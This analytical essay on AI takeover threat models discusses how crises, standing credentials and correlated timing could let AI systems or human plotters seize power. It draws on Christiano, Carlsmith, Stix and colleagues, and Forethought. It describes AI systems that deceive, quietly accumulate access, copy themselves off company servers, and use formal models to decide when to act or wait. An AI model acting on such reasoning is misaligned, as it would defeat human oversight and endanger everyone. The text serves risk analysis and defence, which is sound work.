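# Standing Access and Windows of Opportunity in AI Power

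## Capability, standing affordances and windows of opportunity

An AI system's practical power is what it can bring about in the world at a given moment. This depends on the system's skill, on the accounts, tools and authorisations it holds, and on the people and institutions around it. A determined actor can deceive, bypass or overpower those people and institutions more easily during a war, a bank panic or a change of regime than in an ordinary year. The literature on AI risk has fairly well-defined terms for skill and access, but only loose ones for the opportunities that such moments create.

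Suppose that an AI agent can run a large computer network as well as a team of experienced engineers. It can do nothing while it sits on a disk that nobody has loaded. Now a small country's interior ministry installs the agent and gives it administrator credentials with no end date. If the agent tried to use those credentials to take over the ministry in a calm year, it would probably fail, because staff would notice strange orders, telephone one another and cut it off. Then the government collapses. Two cabinets claim to be in charge, half the technical staff have stopped coming to work, and officials act on whatever instructions reach them over the network. The agent has no new skills or credentials, but the same attempt now has a fair chance of success. As an invented example, that chance might be zero on the disk, 1 in 100 in the calm year and 1 in 4 during the collapse.

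### Capability, affordance and permission

*Capability* means what a system can do when its users draw out its abilities well and give it adequate resources. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) uses the word this way and notes that performance under such ideal conditions may differ greatly from performance in realistic ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter definition from philosophy: a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Capability differs from propensity, which is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may still be capable of fulfilling it, as users find out when they trick it into doing so.

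An *affordance* is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word for what an environment offers a creature, such as the walkability of a trail. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues apply it to AI and classify capabilities by the affordances they require. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual capability. A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse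 the web has a reachable capability to add them, because it can find a calculator. New affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones, so Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine every proposal to expand a system's access.

A *permission* is an authorisation to use a capability through an affordance. A system can have either access or authorisation without the other. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system may be able to open and read a social media site without being authorised to publish there, or it may be authorised to publish but unable to reach the site. They also describe a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator was able to make a purchase but wasn't authorised to. Told only to find the cheapest option, it bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before any irreversible step.

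Affordances and permissions are part of a scheme that Stix and colleagues propose to guard against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The scheme also covers the deployment context, meaning the task and its setting. For example, an army runs a different risk when it uses an AI system for targeting than when it uses the same system to transcribe old documents. Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outside factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would make loss of control possible, or at what level, whereas an operator can review a credential today. They advise operators to grant an affordance only where the task needs it and to keep each permission to the minimum, a rule known in computer security as the principle of least privilege. The ministry's credentials are a *standing affordance*, meaning an affordance or permission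 that lasts until someone withdraws it, whatever is happening in the world.

Both Apollo papers define affordances as environmental resources *and opportunities* for affecting the world, which groups an administrator password with a week of civil disorder. An auditor who wants to know everything a system could do at a given moment can treat the two together, since contextual capability includes both. The difference matters when deciding how to reduce the danger. Sharkey and colleagues list guardrails, staged release and better security among the ways to constrain affordances. These measures can restrict or revoke access such as a password, but they cannot end civil disorder. An audit that begins only when someone proposes to expand access would also miss the disorder, which can start without any such proposal. Stix and colleagues partly address this problem when they describe high-stakes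 contexts as complex and leaving little time to respond, and when they call for a new review whenever the risk profile changes. However, they treat a deployment context as a task in a particular place, and the same task in the same place can be more dangerous in some years than in others.

Other writers draw the line between capability and access differently. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) define capabilities as the actions that an AI agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has access to, and they list internet access among them. By this definition, giving a model a browser makes it more capable. The definition suits their purpose, which is to help an organisation match safeguards to what its agents can do without a separate rule for every search tool. It is poorly suited to comparing capability with timing, because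 it already counts some access as capability.

### Windows and the chance of success

A *window of opportunity* is a limited period in which the state of the world raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the actor's capability and standing affordances stay the same. The quantity at issue is

P(success | capability, access, state of the world),

the probability that an attempt succeeds, given those conditions. A window is open when this probability exceeds its value in ordinary times for the same actor with the same access. In the ministry, the invented figures make the collapse worth a factor of 25.

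It can be hard to say whether capability has stayed the same, because some capabilities are defined partly by the surroundings. A system that persuades one calm reader in fifty may persuade one frightened reader in five, and an observer could describe the difference as greater capability or as an easier audience. The solution is to measure capability on a fixed test, here persuading calm readers, and attribute any increase caused by panic to the state of the world. The figures for the ministry follow that convention.

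The *timing claim* holds that whether an actor gains power depends more on when the attempt is made than on how capable the actor is. This is hard to interpret for a single event. If the chance of success is roughly a product of capability, access and circumstance, asking which of them produced the success is like asking whether a field owes its area to its length or its width. But one can follow a single actor through several moments, or compare several actors at the same moment, and see where the chance of success varies more. A *coup*, an illegal attempt by people inside the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive, comes close to the comparison across moments, because the plotters have inside access by definition and most officers stay in post from one month to the next.

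Writers on AI takeover also speak of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an actor would succeed in taking over if it tried. This definition has the same form as the philosophers' formula for capability, but with the actual world in place of suitable test conditions. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists reasons why a forcible seizure of power by an AI system might fail: people would probably retaliate, they would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and in a world with several competing systems they might ally with some against others. Each of these lowers the chance of success without reducing it to zero. It is therefore more exact to say that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its chance of success, if it tried, is above a chosen high threshold, say 95 per cent. An actor can then gain the advantage without improving at all. If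 its chance is 80 per cent in calm times and 96 per cent while the government has collapsed, it gains a decisive strategic advantage when the government falls and loses it when order returns.

### Machiavelli, Morriss and the philosophers of ability

Niccolò Machiavelli made much the same distinction in chapter 6 of *The Prince*, which discusses rulers who found new states by their own arms and ability. He calls the opening *occasione* and the ability *virtù*, which covers skill, energy and nerve more than moral goodness. Moses, Romulus and Cyrus, he writes, owed fortune only their opportunity, which gave them the material they shaped. Moses had to find the people of Israel enslaved in Egypt, and so ready to follow him out. Cyrus had to find the Persians discontented. In his account, each ruler needed both the opening and the ability to succeed.

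Read literally, the chapter treats opportunity and ability as both necessary and ranks neither, so it does not support the timing claim. Its examples are all men who succeeded, so a reader cannot learn from them how many equally gifted people never met an opening, or how many openings went unused. The study of historical turning points has a more exact counterpart to Machiavelli's image of matter and form. It distinguishes *permissive conditions*, which loosen the usual constraints and make large change possible without determining what the change will be, from *productive conditions*, which determine the outcome while the constraints are loose. In the case of Moses, the bondage in Egypt was the permissive condition and his response to it was the productive one.

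In *Power* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished ability from "ableness". *Power to and power over* (2012) explains that ability covers every outcome people could bring about if certain conditions occurred, while ableness covers only those they can bring about under the conditions that actually hold. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is on the baseline with racquet and ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court and without equipment. In one family of theories, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* adds that abilities tend to be stable features of a person that can be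 relied on in many situations, whereas opportunities are what the world happens to present.

Neither pair quite isolates a window of opportunity. The player far from the court lacks a racquet, which is an affordance. If she stood on the baseline with her racquet in a gale, she would lack the right moment instead. "Ableness" and "specific ability" don't separate these two cases, much like the Apollo definition. *Power to and power over* proposes dropping the word "ableness", arguing that power, properly understood, already means what one can do under actual conditions. That may be right for a general theory of power, but it still doesn't distinguish a missing affordance from a missing window.

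Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of reducing power to the resources people use to exercise it. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, because how much power money gives depends on how much money everyone else has. The same is true of credentials. When half the ministry's staff have lost their access and nobody answers the telephone, the agent's unchanged password gives it more power than before. A standing affordance can thus stay the same while the power it gives changes with events, and a window is often just a rise in that power.

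Dowding also adopts the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Power is the probability of getting it if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people want. *power and luck* (2012) quotes him as saying that an actor's luck varies with the preferences of others while its power remains the same. Oddly, this makes some windows a matter of luck and others a matter of power. The Persians wanted a change of masters, so on Dowding's account Cyrus was to that extent lucky. A rebel commander who marches past an arsenal that an earthquake has just wrecked is to that extent powerful, because the arsenal is wrecked whatever anybody wants. A window as defined above includes both cases, since both raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. The distinction still matters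 for defence, because a government can rebuild an arsenal faster than it can regain the population's support.

### Hard cases

We can classify most, but not all, unclear cases by asking whether the advantage would end when someone withdraws it (a standing affordance) or when the world changes (a window of opportunity).

An operator authorises an agent to change firewall rules between two and three o'clock. This permission belongs on the access side of the formula, because at two o'clock the agent's access changes and the rest of the world does not. It is not a standing affordance, because it lapses without anyone withdrawing it. It is easy to confuse with a window of opportunity, because an agent that wanted to misuse either would have to hurry. Longer access is more likely to coincide with a crisis. If each year carries a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that lasts a month, a one-hour permission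 at a random time has about a 0.8 per cent chance of falling within one. An agent whose access lasts ten years has a 65 per cent chance of holding it when at least one crisis begins.

A configuration error that leaves access open counts as a standing affordance, even though nobody meant to grant that access. It persists until someone finds and closes it, whether or not there is a crisis. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it is an affordance without a permission. The actions it allows are reachable capabilities until the agent discovers the gap, and contextual capabilities afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues similarly treat leaked or stolen model weights as an unplanned growth in a system's affordances. Technicians repair errors more slowly during a crisis, and that delay is part of the window of opportunity, while the open access is still a standing affordance.

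An emergency power that no parliament ever repeals involves both a window of opportunity and a standing permission. The emergency is the window, because it lets a government win a vote that it would lose in normal times. The power that the vote confers is a permission, which is temporary if the statute makes it lapse when the emergency ends. If ending it takes a new decision, the permission is standing from its first day, even while everyone calls it provisional, as with the Reichstag Fire Decree of 1933, which stayed in force for twelve years.

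Openings that the actor itself creates are harder. An actor that blacks out a city in order to move in the dark has changed the state of the world, and for its next step the window is real. But the actor did not have to wait for it. Say that it can cause the blackout with probability 0.2, that it would then succeed half the time, and that with the lights on it would succeed 2 per cent of the time. If a failed attempt at sabotage goes unnoticed, its overall chance is

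0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116,

or nearly 12 per cent. All of this is available to the actor on an ordinary day, and a better saboteur would have a higher figure. A self-made opening therefore counts towards capability and access. In Sharkey and colleagues' vocabulary it is a reachable capability, and so is a system's skill, which worries Stix and colleagues, at manipulating users into granting it more access. The test is whether the opening would have come anyway. Where an actor only worsens a crisis that was already under way, the honest answer is to split the credit, and in a historical case the evidence may not allow that.

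A ten-year transition, such as a decade in which AI agents take over most office work, is a window only against a very long baseline. A historian who compares centuries can treat the decade as a single opening, but for an actor that plans in weeks, next month is as good as this one. A window also requires capability and access to stay the same, which they would not do over ten years of AI development. A rising chance of success could therefore come from better systems, broader access or weaker institutions, with no way to separate them. It is better to class the decade as a permissive condition and keep the word "window" for shorter openings inside it, such as the months between a new system's arrival in a ministry and the first competent audit.

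Some crises recur every year, such as a flood season or a budget deadline that empties half the offices. Each occurrence is a window because it is brief and raises the odds of success, but the yearly pattern is permanent. An actor whose access lasts twelve months is certain to meet one, so timing determines the month of the attempt but has little effect on whether it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "local" abilities, which an agent can exercise only in a narrow range of conditions, like a player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind. If the wind drops every evening, the restriction hardly limits her. Regularity also helps defenders, who can bring in extra staff for the flood season but not for a coup that nobody expects.

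### How a window becomes a standing affordance

The two kinds of advantage also turn into each other. During the collapse, the agent in the ministry can ask for credentials to the finance ministry's network so that civil servants continue to be paid, and an exhausted official agrees. The window closes when order returns some weeks later, but the agent keeps the credentials, because a standing affordance lasts until someone withdraws it. This improves the agent's prospects in every later quiet year. If a is the access it held before and a′ the access it holds now, then P(success | capability, a′, calm) is greater than P(success | capability, a, calm). The agent has also risked very little, since a request for access reveals much less about its intentions than an open bid for control.

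This works because granting access is easier than taking it back. The grant took one decision under pressure, but to reverse it, someone has to remember that the credentials exist, work out what would stop functioning without them and argue for losing a useful service. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that limits on affordances and permissions make an AI system less useful, so the incentive to loosen them grows as systems improve. They also describe a lasting condition, a "state of vulnerability", in which a system already has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control. An end date on each grant weakens the mechanism considerably, because the credentials then lapse unless an official renews them after the emergency.

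End dates do not stop every temporary permission from becoming a standing affordance. Stix and colleagues observe that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Even without a crisis, an agent that held such access for an hour could create an account that remains after the access ends.

Conversion makes it harder to judge from the historical record how much timing matters. If the agent obtains credentials during a collapse and uses them to take control two years later, in a quiet year, an observer who looks only at the date of the takeover will attribute the success to lasting access and miss the crisis that provided that access.

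## The argument that AI could gain power during a crisis

The agent in the ministry owes its improved prospects to a collapse that it did nothing to cause. Several writers on AI risk fear the same thing on a much larger scale. They describe AI systems that people could contain in an ordinary year but might lose control of during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

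1. Some AI systems would fail if they tried to gain power in ordinary times but would succeed in disrupted ones.
2. Disruptions are frequent enough that one will probably occur while systems are in that range.
3. Many systems would act, or fail, together at such a time.
4. What they gained would outlast the disruption.

Some writers use much the same reasoning when they compare AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who arrived amid epidemics and civil wars. Someone who gives each of the argument's four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument 24 per cent. An AI system might also gain power without a crisis, either by sheer strength or because people gladly hand over control, and much of the disagreement is about whether those routes are more likely.

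### Christiano on heightened vulnerability

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). His story begins with developers training AI systems for ordinary commercial use by keeping whatever scores well on some objective. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also score well, because good performance gets a system deployed and trusted. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

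At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give policy advice sensible enough that people keep asking for it. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company steals money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off. People understand the general danger, but they can't tell how large it is and the remedies are expensive, so they may do little until they get a clear warning. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

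Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large share of them failed at once. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to behave well, because they stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from the existing order. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come in "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, both because recovery would first become impossible at such a time and because these events produce local shocks. A few systems malfunction in response to a shock and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained in and fail too, and frightened people add failures of their own.

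Suppose that society's ability to recover falls slowly as automation spreads, and dips sharply during every war or disaster. If the dips are deep and the general decline is slow, the ability to recover will almost certainly first reach zero during a dip. But if the decline continues, that ability will reach zero in calm times a few years later anyway, so the crisis only makes the catastrophe happen sooner. Avoiding the crisis would prevent the catastrophe only if people used the extra years to repair the automated systems or depend on them less. Christiano thinks that reducing this dependence would take an explicit, large-scale effort and might be very expensive, so a run of quiet years might only delay the catastrophe.

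Christiano also describes a version without any catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response has to pass through the same automated institutions. He therefore sees a crisis as the likely occasion for losing control, but not a necessary one.

### Systems that need a crisis

The claim that some systems would succeed in gaining power only during a crisis implies a range of capability, from just enough to succeed in a crisis to enough to succeed at any time.

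Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI takeover, concentrates on systems too capable to need a crisis. His examples of a dangerous level of intelligence include a system that can design a microscopic machine, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. A war would hardly make any of these steps easier. If AI development jumps quickly to that level, systems spend little time at the levels where a crisis could help them, and the state of the world is almost irrelevant.

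In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligent agent a decisive strategic advantage. By the time that agent arrived, he argues, earlier and somewhat weaker systems would already have put a great deal of effort into improving computer security, testing the monitoring and watching for misbehaviour. Unless development had become very centralised, rival companies would also have strong systems. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is built on a similar expectation. In this scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, enters 2027 with two competitors only one month behind it, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

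A leading system with close rivals would stay in the range for longer because it would have more opposition to overcome, but most of that opposition would be other AI systems. Carlsmith points out that people who rely on some powerful systems to check others are vulnerable if the systems team up, or if each independently stops following instructions. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore preserves the idea of a range, but it makes the danger depend more on many systems acting at once.

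Kulveit and colleagues dispute the same premise from the opposite side. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and other large social systems through many small steps, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. Existing trends and incentives would be enough. On this view, nobody has to try to take power, so it makes little sense to ask when an attempt would succeed. The loss of influence would come entirely from standing access, which employers and governments keep extending for reasons that are sound in each case.

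*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But the paper's detailed pathway, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities, has no such event. The definition therefore allows for a crisis but doesn't show that one is required.

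*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for all assuming, sometimes without saying so, that technical progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, since the economic trends in question could take decades, and few decades pass without a war or depression in an important country. But a war could either slow the loss of human influence by destroying chip factories or speed it up by leading governments to automate their ministries. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't change the range. It is a separate route to the same end, and the more likely it is, the less the timing of a crisis matters.

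### How often a crisis arrives in time

Whether a crisis occurs while systems are in the range depends on how long they stay there. Suppose that the relevant kind of crisis comes at random, on average once in ten years. If systems remain in the range for T years, the chance that at least one crisis begins in that time is

1 − e^(−T/10).

The chance is 39 per cent if systems take five years to pass through the range, but 5 per cent if rapid progress carries them through it in six months. Faster progress therefore weakens this premise considerably, even though it makes AI more dangerous in most other respects. This is compatible with Christiano's story, which assumes broad deployment over several years. He writes that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations come closer to the familiar picture of a system that surprises its creators, with the same basic problems playing out inside a laboratory.

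The length of the range also depends on the size of the crisis. Regional floods happen every year but would help only a system already close to gaining power. A war between great powers might give a much weaker system a chance, but such wars are rare. Because the word "crisis" covers both, it is easy to make the mistake of combining the frequency of floods with the effects of a world war.

Crises can also tighten access to computer systems. After a serious cyberattack, operators reset passwords, disconnect networks and ask for human approval of changes that software used to make alone. An army at war may guard its systems more closely than in peacetime. AI agents would then have less access than before, and their chance of gaining power could fall just when the disorder was greatest.

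Whether a crisis loosens or tightens controls on AI probably depends on what people believe caused it. If they blame an AI system, they will probably restrict AI systems. If the cause is a flood, an epidemic or an enemy army, they are more likely to see AI as a source of extra help. Only disruptions that loosen controls more than they tighten them count as openings, and if half of disruptions do, the figure for a five-year range falls from 39 to 22 per cent. Governments can also lower that share by preparing. Stix and colleagues recommend wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. A plan that automatically suspended an agent's credentials in a national emergency would make some disruptions tighten controls instead of loosening them, but an emergency is also when a hospital or a power company would least like to lose the agent.

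### Many systems at once

Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage: one system seeking power alone, several working together, several acting independently within days, and several acting independently over many months. A war or disaster affects each type differently.

| Type of advantage | What has to be true | What a war or disaster adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system would succeed without help from other AI systems | Better odds for that system |
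| Coordination | A group of systems would succeed together, and its members are able to coordinate | Weaker monitoring of their communications |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if enough systems sought power within a short period, without coordinating | A reason for unconnected systems to act in the same period |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose control if enough systems sought power over a long period, without coordinating | Slower repairs after each attempt |

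Two AI agents that have never heard of each other might each escape from a company's computers and copy themselves onto servers in different countries. If the escapes are six months apart, the authorities can contain the first and recover before the second begins, but if they are three days apart, the authorities may contain neither. Agents that can communicate could agree on a date. Agents that can't communicate need an outside event that they all notice, such as a war or a disaster. Disruption therefore matters most for short-term correlation, because it lets these agents act at around the same time without communicating.

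A crisis can make unconnected AI agents much more likely to attempt to gain power at the same time. Suppose twelve such agents will each make one attempt in a random week of the coming year, and the authorities can handle two attempts in a week but not three. The chance that any week of the year brings three or more is about 7 per cent. If a war breaks out and each agent has a one in four chance of making its attempt in the first week, the chance of three or more attempts that week is 61 per cent, even though the agents are no more capable than before and most of them still do nothing that week.

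An early attempt by one AI system to gain power could have a similar effect. Other systems that see the attempt may expect it to create the disorder they need. They may also fear that people will inspect every AI system more closely after dealing with the first, or hope for a share of the power if it succeeds. Cutting the communication lines between agents would prevent deliberate coordination but would do little against this effect, since the agents would still learn of the attempt.

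The number of systems that would respond depends on how similar they are. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are very likely to share the same faults. Models from companies that use different training methods are less likely to, so one company's model might remain trustworthy when another's does not. A government that ran all its ministries on copies of a single model would lose this protection. Copies could also form a single group more easily, though even they might want different things if each cared only about its own future.

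#### How an opening changes the decision to act

The figure of one in four leaves out why an agent would act at all. Carlsmith treats the decision as a choice between the best option that involves going rogue, which means seeking power in ways that people did not intend, and the best option that doesn't. The choice depends on the chance of success, p, and four other things. *Ambition* (A) is how much the system values the power it would get. *Inhibition* (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, such as lying. *Failure aversion* (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing. *Satisfaction* (S) is how good it finds carrying on as normal. He gives the example of an employee who has even odds of getting away with stealing ten million dollars from her company, but who also has to consider her conscience, the police, life on the run and how much she likes her job.

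Carlsmith presents the scheme as a diagram. In a simplified form, the system goes rogue if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S,

which is the same as

p > (S + F) / (A − I + F),

provided that the denominator is positive. Take A = 100, I = 20, F = 60 and S = 20. The system acts if its chance of success is above 57 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent in peacetime and 70 per cent during a war, the war changes its decision. A system with the same values but an inhibition of 75 has a threshold of 94 per cent, and it stays put in both cases. A crisis is therefore decisive only for systems whose threshold lies between their chances in calm and in disorder.

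A crisis can change the other quantities too. Failure has less serious consequences for a system when nobody has time to investigate it. If F falls to 20, the threshold for the first system drops to 40 per cent, so even a modest opportunity would be enough to justify an attempt. A system that expects its operators to replace it after the war has less to lose by acting now. But war may also ruin the factories and computers that made power worth having, which lowers A and raises the threshold. Supporters of the crisis argument tend to discuss only the chance of success, but the other changes may not always favour an attempt.

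When an AI system is nearly certain to succeed in taking power, its aversion to failure hardly matters, and if it has many possible routes, it can probably find one that avoids its inhibitions. Carlsmith thinks the traditional case for expecting AI takeover relied on this extreme situation. When success is uncertain enough for a crisis to make a difference, the details of the system's motives matter much more, and so do partial safeguards. Developers can slightly strengthen the system's inhibitions and slightly lower its chance of success, which together may be enough to prevent an attempt even if neither would be alone. Societies deal with crime similarly, by locking doors and teaching children not to steal.

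This argument assumes AI systems that make plans, carry them out and care about results far enough ahead to benefit from power. Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these traits on purpose, because a good assistant needs them, but he is less sure about the long horizon, since many useful tasks take only minutes. A system that cares about nothing beyond the next ten minutes will not wait years for a war, although it might exploit one already under way if it could gain from it quickly enough. AI systems could also fail together without having any motives. In Christiano's cascade, some may break down simply because the world no longer resembles their training data.

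#### A malfunction as the trigger

Stix and colleagues explain the timing of a loss of control without appealing to an outside crisis. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has or could get enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, and compare it to sitting on a powder keg. The catalyst, their term for what sets off the loss of control, is always a malfunction of the AI system. It may be misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", in which they don't. As an example of a pure malfunction, they cite GPT-2 and GPT-3, older language models that responded strangely to certain rare strings of text. When asked about one such string, a model explained the word "distribute" instead.

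They conclude that a society in this state would very probably lose control sooner or later, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and every change in its abilities, access or setting creates a new risk. If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be 18 per cent over twenty years and 63 per cent over a century. Losing control might then take longer than the service life of any particular system, though not longer than society's use of AI.

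This account works better for pure malfunctions than for misalignment. A malfunction happens at a particular time, but a system can have the wrong goals for years without acting on them, so misalignment alone does not explain when control is lost. Stix and colleagues allow for such delays in what they call suspended loss of control, where a system might be quietly accumulating resources, or safeguards might be holding it back, and people may not know which. Something then has to end the suspension. An outside crisis could do so by weakening the safeguards or improving an attempt's chance of success. A crisis could also make pure malfunctions more common by giving systems unfamiliar inputs. The two explanations are compatible, but if most malfunctions turned out to be unrelated to events in the world, limits on access would deserve more attention than the timing of crises.

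#### Waiting for access instead of a crisis

A misaligned system might do better by gaining power through wide deployment than by acting in a crisis. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligent AI deceives the United States government while the government uses it to industrialise rapidly. The AI wants a wide rollout and gets it easily because people want it too. It uses its skill at planning and persuasion to keep the rollout smooth, and the remaining opponents lose credibility. Once there are enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

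The timing of that attack depends on the number of robots. The attack does not require a war or disaster to weaken the defenders, and disorder might even hinder it by interrupting production. If people are going to hand over everything a system needs, attempting to gain power during an early crisis is an unnecessary risk. This undermines the premise that systems would act together during a disruption, at least for systems that can expect more access next year than they have today.

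A supporter of the crisis argument can reply that few systems could count on so much cooperation. The AI in this ending can largely manage public opinion, and it has so much influence over the government that a shutdown is very unlikely. A weaker system faces rivals, audits and replacement by a newer model, so an opening this month may be worth more to it than a promise of access next year. A race that lasts for years is a permissive condition rather than a window, though one could call it a kind of crisis because it makes people hurry. The scenario is presented as a best guess at one of many possible futures, and is meant to be accurate rather than to recommend either ending. It shows that a takeover without a crisis is a coherent possibility, but we can't learn from a single story how common that route is compared with a takeover during a crisis.

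### People who use AI to seize power

The one who gains power in this argument may also be a person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over a country. It identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties. A few people could also keep the most powerful AI capabilities in planning, weapons design or hacking for themselves. The whole analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in such fields.

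In this version, one person can give all the systems the same order, so it does not depend on independent systems acting at the same moment. Coups normally fail when too few soldiers join in, and an automated force removes that difficulty. The force can also be smaller than the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

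Crises matter mostly because they affect decisions to deploy AI. War, or the threat of it, could lead an army to buy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whether they should follow a head of state's orders that conflict with the law. Epidemics, natural disasters and political instability could prompt a leader to install AI systems under emergency powers with little oversight. Haste could also lead developers to reuse the same software in many weapons, so that a hacker could seize a large share of them by exploiting a few flaws. In each case the emergency creates a lasting opportunity to seize power, so a coup could come long after the crisis has ended.

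In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a scientist in charge of a national AI project makes all its systems secretly loyal to him, and the army then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks built with them. When the president moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the scientist orders combat robots to surround the White House. The conflict gives him a motive and determines when he acts, but he is able to act because he already has access to the systems. The paper also describes a private company secretly and rapidly building up robots, which requires no crisis.

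In another scenario, a head of state has his AI systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Because he creates the crisis himself, this scenario does not support the timing claim, although to the public it would look like a leader exploiting a real crisis. AI could also cause real turmoil through job losses and sharper international rivalry, and Forethought cites research that links such upheaval to a higher risk of coups.

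The same authors think that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. If so, removing easy opportunities would prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could undo the safeguards. This part of their argument gives the most support to the view that timing matters. But the opportunities they have in mind include easy access to powerful AI and a chance to insert secret loyalties, and a careless organisation can offer both for years.

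### Whether the gain would last

People can rebuild after a natural disaster ends, but Christiano argues that after an AI catastrophe, sophisticated influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably could not get rid of them. Human plotters could also use AI to keep the power they had gained. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might stop cooperating. Forethought argues that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace all of them, including the allies who had helped him to power, and perhaps stay in office indefinitely.

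One objection is that inquiries follow crises. After a financial collapse or a failed coup, legislators ask who had access to what, and they often take some of it away. Christiano himself expects that a clear warning could prompt the response that people had put off. How much this helps depends on how far the danger has already developed. Carlsmith distinguishes local vulnerability, in which a system might succeed at some misbehaviour without a serious risk of a full loss of control, from global vulnerability, in which such a failure might be irrecoverable. In the local case, a system might be able to manipulate its own training, for example, but be unable to escape from the company's computers. If a crisis exposes the problem, the developers can learn from it and correct it.

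Frequent crises could protect people as well as endanger them. If crises are common, the first one that a misaligned system exploits is likely to come while AI systems are still relatively weak, so its gains would be small and people could still reverse them. This would also give people an early warning. If crises are rare, the first may come when systems are much stronger and society has no practice in restraining them. The argument that AI could gain power during a crisis is strongest if people ignore early warnings.

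They might ignore it because the systems are too useful to remove, as with the ministry agent that has credentials for the finance network. A more heavily automated state would have a worse problem, because the order to withdraw access might have to pass through the systems that have that access.

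## Formal models of acting now or waiting

Carlsmith's inequality compares going rogue with carrying on as normal. An agent whose access will last can also behave well for now and make its attempt later, when its chances are better. Whether waiting is better depends on how often opportunities arise and how long the agent can expect to keep its position.

### A simple waiting model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An actor can make one attempt to gain power, and failure is final. The attempt succeeds with probability p₀ in ordinary times and p₁ during a window. Windows arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Meanwhile the actor may lose its position at any time, because a company replaces a model, say, or a president dismisses a general. This happens at an average rate of δ a year. The chance that a window comes before removal is the window's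 share of the two rates, so an actor that waits has an overall chance of success of

λ/(λ + δ) × p₁.

Waiting is better if this is greater than p₀, which is the same as

δ < λ(p₁/p₀ − 1).

| Actor | p₀ | p₁ | λ | δ | Chance if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with a secure position | 2% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% | Wait |
| Weak, with an insecure position | 2% | 30% | 0.1 | 2 | 1.4% | Act now |
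| Strong | 90% | 98% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | Act now |

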